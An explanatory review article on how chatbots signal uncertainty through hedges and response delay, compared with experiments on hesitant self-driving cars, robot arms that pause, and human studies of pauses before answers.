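# Hedging and response delay as signals of AI uncertainty, compared with hesitant vehicles

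## What it takes for a cue to convey uncertainty

Self-driving cars and chatbots work from incomplete information and are sometimes uncertain. A car that cannot predict whether a pedestrian will cross may brake unevenly, and a chatbot may write "perhaps" or take twenty seconds to start its reply. People use this behaviour to judge how much to trust the machine, and they may judge wrongly.

Research on both kinds of machine borrows from the way people show doubt. Someone who hesitates before answering or says "I think so" usually leaves the listener less sure of the answer. Roboticists have copied the pause and the false start. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, pick up phrases like "probably" and "it seems" from the human writing they learn from. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a virtual car brake jerkily to express low confidence, but many of the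 pedestrians who encountered it found the motion hard to interpret.

A cue copied from people may not work the same way in a machine. People often pause because they are working out an answer, while a chatbot's delay may come from a busy server. Luo and colleagues also stress that uncertainty is different from malfunction, though the two are easy to confuse. A car that has poor visibility at night and registers low confidence is working as it should.

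### Explicit and implicit signals

A *cue* is anything observable from which a person infers a machine's inner state, such as a phrase, a pause or the way a vehicle brakes. Some roboticists use "signal" for what a designer deliberately builds in and "cue" for whatever a person interprets, a distinction that *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023) discusses. The broad sense of "cue" is more useful for chatbots, since nobody designed most of the delays that users notice.

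An *explicit signal* states the degree of confidence, as when a display on the front of a car shows "20%". An *implicit signal* leaves the person to infer it. Researchers disagree about how to define the two. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) collects the rival definitions. Some researchers count communication as explicit when it is deliberate, others only when it is also unambiguous. Campos and Adorno classify it by whether the receiver can interpret it directly or has to make a subjective inference. Their test suits language models best, because it depends on what a reader has to infer, and there is no agreed way to establish whether a model's "perhaps" is deliberate.

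A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) recounts the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 argument that many statements are true to a degree, and that hedges make them fuzzier or less fuzzy. Hedges can be partly explicit and partly implicit. "I'm not sure" states doubt openly but leaves the reader to judge how much. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) classes it as explicit, along with "I'm 70% sure". That makes sense for a paper that separates what a model writes about its confidence from what researchers compute from its internal probabilities. But a user deciding whether to check an answer needs the number that "I'm not sure" leaves out, so for that user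 the hedge is implicit.

A hedge such as "possible" can stand for a wide range of probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

The words "may" and "might" do not necessarily express doubt. Ulmer and colleagues give the example of telling someone that they might have misunderstood a paragraph, which is often just politeness. People also hedge to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. A model that has learned from such sentences can reproduce them without being uncertain, and *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that research on language models does not distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of doubt. Models also hedge more in Japanese than in English, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident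 language models, across languages* (2025), and this difference may be due as much to Japanese writing conventions as to what the models know.

A published key can turn a hedge into something close to an explicit signal. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out a "calibrated language" in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. In it, "extremely likely" means a probability of 95 to 100%, as Future Earth's *Medium confusion* explains. There are also steps between a hedge and an explicit signal. European food-safety guidance, the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, compares "likely" with "66–90% chance" and "about 80% chance". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people against a scheme of this kind.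 Numbers produced better agreement than words alone, and adding words to the numbers brought no further gain.

Listeners have to interpret numerical probabilities too. Speakers round, so "65%" often means "about 65%". *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) argued that people who answer "50" when asked for a probability often mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of having no idea.

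*Response delay*, the time between a user's request and the reply, is at the far end of the scale because it contains no statement. Its first part is the time to first word, which Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, measure as "time to first token" (a token is a word or part of one). They treat twenty seconds as realistic for models that reason at length before answering. A wait like that may reflect a hard question, a long document or heavy server traffic, but the user sees only that no text has appeared. According to earlier research that Tan and colleagues summarise, people interpret a long wait as deliberation when they expect a complex task and as failure when they expect speed.

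### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

A cue of uncertainty could track either the model's *internal confidence*, a measure of certainty taken from the model itself, or its *accuracy*, whether its answers are right.

Researchers often estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. Terranova and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to a model ten times and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence, so a model that picks B seven times out of ten has a confidence of 0.7. For free-text answers, Liu and Cohan (*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, 2026) generate extra responses to the same question and compute, for each sentence of the original, the fraction of those responses that do not contradict it. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also look directly at the probabilities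 the model assigns to A, B, C and D. Ordinary users normally see none of this. The car's equivalent of this confidence is its software's estimate of the probability that a pedestrian intends to cross.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the claims that a well-calibrated model holds at 70% confidence, about 70% are right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c* for every level *c*. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error:

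ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ |

Researchers sort the *N* answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin *b*, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers *n*ᵦ in its bin. A perfect score is zero, which means average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless to someone who wants to know which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the limiting case of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The ability to separate them is called discrimination, or sensitivity. A common measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen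 right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect discrimination.

A model with middling discrimination must withhold many correct answers to make far fewer errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and scores 0.71 on this measure of discrimination. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold so many of its least confident answers that it lost 52% of its correct ones.

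If a model hedges every answer, the hedge may suit its overall error rate but doesn't help users judge any particular answer. An *informative cue* appears at different rates depending on whether the machine's confidence is high or low, or whether the machine is right or wrong. A hedge can be informative about internal confidence and much less so about accuracy, because a model can consistently have high confidence in something false.

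### From the machine's state to a person's action

For a machine's uncertainty to help a person, four links must hold: the machine's *state*, the *cue* it gives, the person's *reading* of that cue, and the *action* that follows. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

- The state can be out of line with the world. A model may give the same false answer every time somebody asks, with high internal confidence. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes". A faithful cue passes them on.
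- The cue can come loose from the state. In their experiment Tan and colleagues used software to hold the time to first word at two, nine or twenty seconds, whatever the user had asked. By design, the wait carried no information about how sure the model was.
- The reading can be wrong. Liu and Cohan raise the possibility that a model writes "perhaps" consistently when its confidence is high. Such a "perhaps" would be informative, and nearly everyone would take it the wrong way.
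- The action can be poor after a correct reading. A pedestrian may see that the car is unsure and step out anyway because the bus is about to leave. A user may rightly doubt an answer and have no means of checking it.

A person *misreads* a cue by inferring the wrong state from it, and is *misled* if the misreading leads to a worse judgement or action than a correct reading would have. Suppose a pedestrian takes a car's jerky braking for a mechanical fault when the car is unsure. If the pedestrian waits for the car to stop, as they would have done for an unsure car, they have misread the cue but have not been misled. A person can also be harmed without misreading anything, for example by correctly reading a chatbot as confident and accepting an answer that turns out to be false. Clearer wording would not have helped, because the fault was in the chatbot's state rather than in how it was expressed.

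Psychologists have long measured such links separately. Egon Brunswik's "lens model" treats a judgement as an inference from several uncertain cues. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* describes its use for judgements of other people, where a listener infers a speaker's emotion from its effect on the voice. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies the model to nurses and uses three correlations: between the cues and the patient's true condition, between the cues and the nurse's judgement, and between the judgement and the true condition. A nurse whose judgements are inaccurate may be weighing good cues badly or may have only poor cues, and the first two correlations are needed to tell which.

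Research on language models uses a similar measure, with a similar problem. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) defines a "calibration gap" as the difference between how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in its answers does. A "discrimination gap" is the corresponding difference in how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps combine the effects of the cue and of how people read it, so a large gap may mean that the model's wording did not convey its uncertainty or that readers overlooked it. Terranova and colleagues measured a model's internal confidence, the confidence it expresses in words and the confidence readers perceive separately, and found that the three do not match.

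For the same reason, an experiment in which researchers write the hedges can show how people interpret them and what they do next, but not whether a chatbot's own hedges indicate that it is uncertain.

### A worked example

In an invented example, two chatbots answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right. Chatbot A hedges 20% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, while Chatbot B hedges 5% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

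| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Share of hedged answers that are right | 16 of 22 (73%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Share of unhedged answers that are right | 64 of 78 (82%) | 76 of 82 (93%) |

A user who ignored the wording would give every answer an 80% chance of being right. A's hedge lowers that chance to 73%, and the absence of a hedge raises it to 82%, so A's hedge carries little information. B's hedge lowers the chance to 22%.

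The difference comes from how many times more often each one hedges on wrong answers than on right ones. Before a reader looks at the wording, the odds that an answer is wrong are 20 to 80, or 0.25. By Bayes's rule, a hedge multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two hedging rates. For A that ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, so the odds become 0.375, a 27% chance of error. For B it is 70/5, or 14, so the odds become 3.5, a 78% chance of error. Counting hedges would mislead a reader, because A hedges more often than B, 22 times against 18, and would seem the more candid of the two.

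A user who checks all 22 of A's hedged answers finds 6 errors, compared with an average of between 4 and 5 if the 22 answers were picked at random. A user who checks all 18 of B's hedged answers finds 14 errors.

Suppose the same reader uses both chatbots and takes every hedge to mean even odds and every plain statement to mean certainty. Real users come close to treating plain statements this way. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. The reader underestimates the accuracy of A's hedged answers by 23 percentage points and overestimates that of its plain ones by 18. For B, the reader overestimates both, by 28 points for hedged answers and 7 for plain ones. The same reading of "perhaps" is therefore too pessimistic for A and too optimistic for B.

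Whether the reader is also misled depends on the stakes. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 1.5, so acting is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 60%. The reader thinks hedged answers are right half the time and therefore rejects them all. With A that is a mistake, because it avoids 6 wrong answers but gives up 16 right ones, for a net loss of 7 points. Rejecting right answers in this way is called *under-reliance*. With B the reader misreads the hedge by more, but rejecting the answers is the correct choice and avoids a net loss of 17 points.

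If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 9 points, as might suit a question about a drug dose, acting on an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The danger now lies in the plain statements, all of which the reader still accepts. B's plain statements are right 93% of the time, so the reader gains 22 points. A's are right only 82% of the time, and the reader loses 62 points because the 14 unhedged errors outweigh the 64 right answers. This loss comes from *over-reliance*, the acceptance of wrong answers.

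## Experiments with hesitant vehicles and robots

Luo and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment on how a self-driving car could communicate its uncertainty to pedestrians. They decided how confident the car was supposed to be and designed its braking to match, so the results show only how people respond to the cues.

### A car that brakes unevenly

Twenty-six people aged 18 to 34, mostly students and young professionals, wore virtual-reality headsets that placed them beside a two-lane street at night. The street had no traffic lights or marked crossing, and pedestrians had no right of way. Participants had to reach a bus stop on the other side by walking across a real indoor hall. A driverless car approached from the right and began to brake 35 metres away.

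Each participant met the car four times, once for each combination of two ways of communicating and two levels of confidence. In two of the encounters, the car braked steadily at 1.7 m/s², and a screen on its front showed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%. In the other two, it showed no percentage and signalled its confidence through changes in speed. For high confidence, it slowed from 11 to 4 m/s, sped up gently to 6 and then stopped. For low confidence, it slowed sharply from 11 to 2 m/s, accelerated abruptly to 7 and then stopped. In all four encounters, the car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped to give way.

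Participants received no explanation of either design and did not know that the car would always stop. In the practice session, a car had driven past without slowing. After each encounter, participants rated the car on seven-point scales, and at the end they gave a ten-minute interview.

The table gives the main results. *F* compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected from chance, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the conditions had no effect. The last column covers interactions, meaning cases where the effect of the confidence level depends on how the car communicated it.

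| Rating | Display against motion, *F*(1,25) | High against low confidence, *F*(1,25) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the cue | 25.66 (p < .001) | 0.42 (p = .522) | None found |
| How confident the car seemed | 24.00 (p < .001) | 9.94 (p = .004) | None found |
| Intuitiveness | 11.17 (p = .003) | 4.00 (p = .056) | 12.07 (p = .002) |
| Perceived safety | 21.44 (p < .001) | 19.80 (p < .001) | None found |
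| Trust | 13.90 (p = .001) | 11.00 (p = .003) | None found |
| User experience | 10.89 (p = .003) | 16.97 (p < .001) | None found |

The display scored higher than the motion on every rating. High confidence scored higher than low confidence on how confident the car seemed, and on safety, trust and user experience. Participants found the low-confidence motion significantly less intuitive than the high-confidence motion, while the 20% and 90% displays did not differ significantly. This interaction is the basis for the claim that hesitant motion is hard to interpret. Nineteen participants preferred the display and seven preferred the motion.

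In the interviews, seven participants described the motion as uncertainty or hesitation, three took it for a system error, three thought the car was changing its mind, and two mentioned confusion. Seven understood the percentage as confidence or certainty and six as the car's accuracy in detecting them, but four took it for the battery level, and one at first thought the screen was showing an advertisement.

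These counts are weaker evidence against the motion than they seem. As many people recognised uncertainty in the braking as recognised confidence in the number. Luo and colleagues group "changing its mind" and "confusion" with ambiguous or malfunctioning behaviour, but both are close to what the designers meant. Only three people clearly inferred a different state, a system error. The counts also come from open conversation and do not add up to 26, so they can't be treated as error rates.

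### What the ratings can support

This experiment does not show that hesitant braking endangers pedestrians, because the reported outcomes are ratings and interviews. The car stopped every time, and Luo and colleagues give no figures for when people stepped into the road or how close the car was when they did. Three participants called the motion dangerous, but their opinion does not establish that anyone crossed unsafely.

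A movement can strike people as odd and still give them roughly the right impression of a car's confidence. Participants rated the car as less confident in the low-confidence conditions, and there was no interaction, so there is no evidence that the braking lowered this rating less than the percentage did. The paper does not compare the two motion conditions separately on this rating, so the effect of motion alone is less certain than the combined effect.

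The comparison between display and motion is confounded because the car with a percentage on its screen braked smoothly, while the car without one always braked unevenly, even when it was supposed to be confident. A confident car has no obvious reason to slow to 4 metres per second and speed up again. Luo and colleagues did not test smooth braking without a percentage, so the higher ratings for safety and trust could come from the information on the screen, the smoother braking, or both. The visibility ratings are also hard to compare, because participants who saw a display answered a question about "the information displayed on the vehicle", and those who saw the motion answered one about "anything special" in its deceleration.

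Contrary to the usual summary of the study, participants on average rated the car as more confident when it displayed 20% than when it moved hesitantly. Luo and colleagues read this off their plots and did not test it statistically. They suggest that the car seemed more confident with the display because it braked more steadily, in which case its movement affected the ratings more than the number on its front did. Hesitant braking may therefore have been better than the display at showing pedestrians that the car was unsure.

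The participants were not necessarily wrong to see the 20% car as fairly confident. Luo and colleagues meant the car's confidence in detecting the pedestrian and predicting that they would cross. But a pedestrian mostly wants to know whether the car will stop, and smooth braking was good evidence that it would. Participants who rated the 20% car as fairly certain may have been correctly judging that it would stop.

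People trusted the car with 90% on its screen more than the one with 20%, though both stopped in the same way, so higher trust is not evidence of better understanding. Participants also disagreed about which numbers were safe. One would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. Twelve said they felt safer when the car communicated its uncertainty, and ten said they felt less safe.

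The paper gives the car's initial speed as 30 km/h, but 11 metres per second is about 40 km/h. A car braking at 1.7 m/s² also takes about 35 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The participants therefore probably saw a car that started at about 40 km/h, and this small discrepancy matters for comparisons with other studies.

### When slow driving looks like giving way

A car's motion can mislead pedestrians. In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. A driverless car approached along a single lane in daylight. It either kept a constant speed, braked gently from the start, or held its speed for a while and then braked harder. The researchers varied its initial speed (25, 40 or 55 km/h) and its initial time to collision (three or six seconds),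 which is how long it would take to arrive without slowing down.

The participants did two tasks with the same scenes. In the first, they crossed the road if they wanted to. In the second, they watched part of the car's approach before the scene disappeared, then said whether the car had been stopping for them or passing. Together, the tasks measure separately what people infer from a movement and what they do about it, which ratings alone cannot do.

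The slower the car, the more often people thought it was stopping, whether or not it was. When it was six seconds away and driving at a constant 25 km/h, nearly 90% judged that it was giving way. This fell to 65% when it was three seconds away, as more people recognised that it was not slowing down.

Yet these misjudgements did not lead to dangerous crossings. Hardly anyone walked out in front of a constant-speed car that was three seconds away, even the one that most people thought was stopping. At six seconds, the constant-speed car produced 32 early crossings in 60 trials at 25 km/h and 37 at 55 km/h, although people were most likely to think it was stopping when it was slow. Tian and colleagues conclude that people who cross early go by the size of the gap and not by what they think the car will do. A car six seconds away is about 42 metres off at 25 km/h and 92 metres off at 55 km/h,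 so the faster car appears to leave more room.

The car's behaviour matters more once it is close. People who had not crossed early were more likely to set off before the car fully stopped if it had approached slowly. Early, gentle braking also helped people recognise that the car was yielding, and more of them crossed before it stopped. When the car braked late and hard, they tended to wait until it had stopped completely.

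This suggests a danger in the hesitant car that Luo and colleagues' ratings could not reveal. To signal low confidence, their car slowed to 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h) and then accelerated to 7 metres per second (about 25 km/h). If people take low speed as a sign of yielding, they may think it is safe to cross just before the car speeds up. A pedestrian who thought the uncertain car was yielding would then be at risk, while one who thought it was faulty would probably hang back. No published crossing times show whether anyone in the virtual street reacted this way. Testing this would require an experiment in which the hesitant car sometimes drives on.

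In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), a slowing car sometimes drove on, although it was not expressing uncertainty. Participants, also at Leeds, wore headsets and stood beside a single-lane road with a queue of cars at a red light to their left. A car coming from the right slowed down in every trial. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped for the pedestrian, and in the other six it slowed only to join the queue. It braked harder when yielding (2.43 m/s²) than when joining the queue (1.52 m/s²). Each participant did three blocks of 30 trials, one with the motion alone, one with a slowly pulsing light band around the windscreen, and one with flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to let someone go first. The lights came on whenever the car slowed, so they were misleading in a fifth of the trials that used them.

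Many people crossed immediately or waited until the car had nearly stopped. The informative crossings happened between these points, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and it was still unclear why it was slowing. When people had only the car's motion to go on, they crossed at that stage in 21% of the trials in which it was yielding and 11% of those in which it was joining the queue, so they could partly tell the difference from the braking. Flashing headlights raised these figures to 34% and 17%.

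There were 14 virtual collisions among the 29 people in the analysis, all in trials where the car was heading for the queue:

- 11 in 174 trials with flashing headlights
- 2 in 174 trials with motion alone
- 1 in 174 trials with the light band.

Only five people had these 14 collisions, 13 of which happened in the first two blocks. Lee and colleagues excluded a thirtieth participant, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials. The totals are small, but the difference between headlights and motion alone was statistically significant. These collisions are much better evidence that people were misled than the ratings of the hesitant car are, and most of them followed a familiar, prominent signal that was false. Lee and colleagues cite similar results from Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020), who found that about 30% of participants collided with a car that signalled it was yielding and then did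 not.

These lights showed that the car intended to give way, but not how sure it was. A sign reading 20% would not mean that the car was going to give way, so the collision figures cannot be applied directly to confidence displays. They do show that making a signal easier to understand can increase the harm when it is wrong.

### Robot arms that pause

The idea of a hesitant machine comes largely from work on robot arms. AJung Moon and colleagues studied what happens when two people reach for the same object and one of them hesitates. They extracted the characteristic acceleration of the hesitating hand, programmed it into a robot arm, and found that people recognised the hesitation. Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* that such gestures express doubt about who has priority. A robot can have this doubt even when it is certain what the object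 is.

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, linked a robot's movements to its uncertainty about what it had understood. The robot followed spoken German instructions to pick up puzzle pieces with an electromagnet and put them down. Its interpretations were uncertain because the speech recogniser got about a fifth of the words wrong, the camera system often confused green with blue, and some pieces had the same shape.

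When choosing a piece, the robot calculated the probability that the speaker meant each one. Its evidence for the choice was the gap between the most likely piece and the runner-up. That evidence set how long it hovered before acting:

waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − evidence)

If the robot gave one piece a probability of 0.6 and the next 0.3, the evidence was 0.3 and the robot waited 2.1 seconds. It also moved more slowly when its confidence was low. Its confidence over a longer stretch was the average of the evidence values in that stretch. In a comparison version, the robot moved at full speed and always waited 1.5 seconds, so its doubt was visible only when it changed course after a correction.

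Twelve students watched videos of both versions, and Hough and Schlangen analysed the ratings of 11. After each piece, the students rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had understood and how confident it was in its decisions. The confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.726 with the robot's internal confidence in the expressive version and 0.398 in the comparison version, so internal confidence accounted for about 53% and 16% of the variation in ratings, respectively. Ratings of understanding followed the robot's own measure closely in both versions, with correlations of 0.921 and 0.841, so the expressive movement mainly helped students judge the robot's confidence.

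This is good evidence that motion can convey the degree of doubt as well as its presence. However, the sample was very small, with each correlation based on 88 ratings from the same 11 people. The students knew they were judging confidence and had no task of their own to distract them. They could also hear the speaker's instructions and corrections. When the robot was waiting to hear where to put a piece, its "confidence" depended partly on elapsed time. It stayed at 1 for four seconds after the last action, then decayed to 0.05 by the tenth second. Some of the agreement may therefore come from observers noticing that nothing had happened for a while.

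Schömbs and colleagues told 36 participants that a factory accident might have left some pills defective. A robot arm appeared to inspect a box of pills, conveyed how confident it was that the box was sound, and packed it. The participant then decided whether to ship the package or set it aside for further testing. The inspection was simulated, and the researchers assigned the confidence values.

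Half the participants read the robot's confidence from its movements, which followed a scheme adapted from Hough and Schlangen. The arm hovered over a box for up to six seconds and took between five and ten seconds to carry it. It hovered for 4.86 seconds at 19% confidence, 0.48 seconds at 92% and not at all at 100%. The other half read the robot's confidence from a phone mounted on the arm, which showed 100 small pill-box icons and lit up a proportion of them. Everyone packed ten boxes with a mostly unsure robot, ten with a mostly confident one and ten with one that was always 100% confident.

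Before the main study, 60 online raters watched clips of the candidate designs and sorted them by level of confidence. They were right 67% of the time for the chosen combination of hovering and slow carrying, and 79% for the icons. For the three low-confidence clips, their accuracy with the motion was 100%, 100% and 90%, slightly better than with the icons. They had trouble telling high confidence from complete confidence, which differed by only half a second of hovering. Low confidence was the easiest level to recognise in the arm, although people had found it hard to interpret in the virtual car.

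In the laboratory, most people in the motion group took the pause as hesitation. One explained that the robot hesitated when it was unsure and "wouldn't stop at all if it was confident". The motion group's average estimates of the robot's confidence rose from 54% in the low batch to 80% in the high batch and 88% in the last. The icon group's estimates were 48%, 73% and 76%. The true averages for the low and high batches were roughly 35% and 80%, because a fifth of the boxes in each came from the opposite range. Both groups therefore overestimated the robot's confidence in the low batch. The estimates are a rough guide, because the researchers asked for the robot's average "uncertainty" but scored the answers as confidence.

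The groups did not differ significantly in trust, but they did in their decisions. The motion group shipped an average of 7.0 out of 10 packages, and the icon group shipped 4.7. When the robot was at 100% throughout, 12 of 18 people in the motion group shipped everything, compared with 7 of 18 in the icon group. Six people in the icon group changed their minds about a package in that batch, and nobody in the motion group did.

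Schömbs and colleagues counted a decision to ship as correct only when the robot was 100% confident. By that standard the motion group did better when the robot was at 100%, but being generally willing to ship is a mistake at 92%. The interviews suggest why the groups differed. Many people who saw icons set a threshold, often 90% or 95%, and some were suspicious of a robot that was 100% confident. People who watched the arm tended to divide its behaviour into confident and not confident. They had read the pauses correctly, but the movement gave them less precise information to act on.

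### Hesitation among other expressions

In most of these experiments, people knew the subject was confidence. It is harder to show that they would think of hesitation unprompted, or distinguish it from other states that look similar.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, addressed the second problem by placing hesitation among four neighbours: confidence, curiosity, fear and inactivity. They describe each state with two quantities, commitment (how far the robot moves towards or away from its goal) and vigilance (how much of its movement goes into looking around and checking). They compute these from qualities that choreographers use to analyse movement:

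commitment = *c*₁ × force + *c*₂ × suddenness

vigilance = *v*₁ × control − *v*₂ × directness

Each quality runs from −1 to +1, and the weights in each line add up to 1. A confident arm has a commitment of +1 and a vigilance of −1, so it goes straight for the object. A curious arm also approaches but keeps checking, while a fearful one retreats as it watches. A purely hesitant arm is near zero on both scales and alternates between approaching and withdrawing.

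The researchers built movements from approaches, pauses, retreats, probing and twitches, and showed viewers videos of them. For every movement, viewers chose the intended state most often, and more often than chance would predict. This is encouraging for robot arms with a wide range of movements. But the most common answer need not be a majority, so many viewers may have chosen a neighbouring state. A car on a road also has fewer options than such an arm. It can slow, pause and speed up, but it can't easily back away from a pedestrian or turn to get a better look.

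In *Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories*, Bangalore Raghu, Lohrmann and colleagues (2025) let viewers describe what they saw in their own words. They recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49, who watched a robot arm perform happy, sad, shy and angry movements and two hesitant ones, one along a straight path and one along a curve. Both hesitant movements included repeated small retreats. Viewers rated the hesitant arm as less competent than the happy, sad and shy ones, and about as competent as the angry one. The retreats seem to have caused the lower ratings, since the straight hesitant movement was otherwise the same as the shy one.

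The researchers interpret the lower ratings as a success, because they wanted the arm to show that it might fail. But doubting a robot's competence is different from recognising that it is unsure about its current task. A viewer who concludes that the arm is generally incompetent may go on distrusting it when it moves confidently. The researchers converted the viewers' free descriptions into scores for pleasantness, intensity and dominance, and do not report how many people wrote "hesitant" or something similar, so it is unclear how often people recognise hesitation without prompting.

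### Why the pause was clearer in an arm than in a car

Of the machines that expressed confidence through movement to human observers, only Hough and Schlangen's robot hesitated because of something it had computed about its task. This made little difference to whether people could read the movement, since Schömbs and colleagues' participants readily recognised hesitation driven by assigned numbers. But it does affect how useful a correct reading is. An observer who notices that a robot is uncertain between two pieces can repeat the instruction, while one who notices a scripted pause learns nothing about the pills.

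Real confidence also tends to vary with things an observer can see or hear. Hough and Schlangen's students heard an instruction, saw two similar pieces and watched the arm slow down. In the virtual street, the darkness was supposed to explain the car's low confidence, but it was just as dark when the car's confidence was 90%. Nothing else in the scene changed with the braking, so participants had little to help them work out what it meant.

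Drivers also slow down for queues, other pedestrians and mechanical trouble, so Lee and colleagues' participants had to work out which kind of slowing they were seeing. There are fewer other explanations for a robot arm that hovers above a box, but there are some. Bector and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhou and colleagues in which pauses and changes of speed altered how confident an arm seemed and what people assumed about the object it was handling. Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026), in *Dance2Hesitate*, note that a pause may look like caution in one setting and malfunction in another. They recorded 14 dancers expressing slight, significant and extreme hesitancy, 11 of whom also guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks. The recordings keep the goal fixed so that researchers can isolate the hesitation, but the team has not yet tested whether observers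 can tell the three levels apart.

Preparation also helped to rule out alternatives. Schömbs and colleagues explained the task and showed a video of the arm at full confidence, so people had a normal movement to compare the pauses with. Luo and colleagues explained nothing, and a participant could encounter the low-confidence braking before seeing the car stop any other way. Part of the difference between the arm and the car may therefore come from the instructions.

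Luo and colleagues' display increased trust, while Schömbs and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between motion and icons. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to the lower stakes of working with a robot arm. But the pill task was meant to be high-stakes, and some participants took it that way. One refused to give the boxes to their own children. The more relevant difference may be that pedestrians had seconds to decide about their own safety, while packers could take their time over a risk to strangers.

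A third comparison is partly consistent with the idea that stakes matter. Cumbal and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Confidence in Delivery Robots*, studied small delivery robots, where a misunderstanding does a passer-by little harm. According to Luo and colleagues, showing the robot's confidence had no significant effect on most measures, although it made the robot seem more predictable, and participants disagreed about whether the information was useful. The study tested visual displays, so it provides little evidence about hesitant movement. No experiment in this section kept the movement the same and varied only what people stood to lose.

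The stakes also determine how precise a cue needs to be. At 92% confidence, the robot arm in Schömbs and colleagues' study hovered for less than half a second, and an observer could easily conclude that it was simply confident. That is precise enough for deciding whether to let a robot sort puzzle pieces, but with medicine it would mean shipping a box that, by the robot's estimate, has an 8% chance of being defective.

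## How people read pauses and hedges in one another

The pause that people recognised in a robot arm imitates the way people pause when they can only partly answer a question. Psychologists have studied this behaviour mostly with quiz questions, because these let them measure separately what a speaker knew, how the reply sounded and how a listener interpreted it.

### Pauses before an answer

Smith and Clark (1993), in *On the course of answering questions*, asked people 40 factual questions in conversation. The participants then rated how sure they were that they would recognise each right answer, a judgement called the *feeling of knowing*, before taking a multiple-choice test on the same questions. The weaker their feeling of knowing, the longer they had taken to answer, and the more often they had said "uh" or "um", ended on a rising tone or added a face-saving remark. The timing was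 reversed for "I don't know", which people said quickly if they had no idea and slowly if they felt they would recognise the answer.

In *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (2003), Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues repeated the study with 20 speakers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and filmed their faces. The table shows the speakers' average feeling of knowing on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Type of reply | Cue | Average with the cue | Average without it |
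|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Delay | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| Answer | "Uh", "um" or "mm" | 5.79 | 6.50 |
| "I don't know" | Delay | 3.81 | 2.40 |
| "I don't know" | "Uh", "um" or "mm" | 5.00 | 2.64 |

(The paper's own tables label the last two columns the other way round, but its text and correlations make the intended order clear.)

Swerts and colleagues suggest that a slow answer and a slow "I don't know" both come from searching for a word. A delay before an answer means the answer did not come easily, while a delay before "I don't know" means the speaker probably had some reason to keep looking. A delay therefore implies different things about the speaker's knowledge depending on the reply that follows.

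In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated Smith and Clark's study and played the recorded replies to other people, who judged how well each speaker knew the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or ended on a rising tone, but higher ratings to an "I don't know" that came late.

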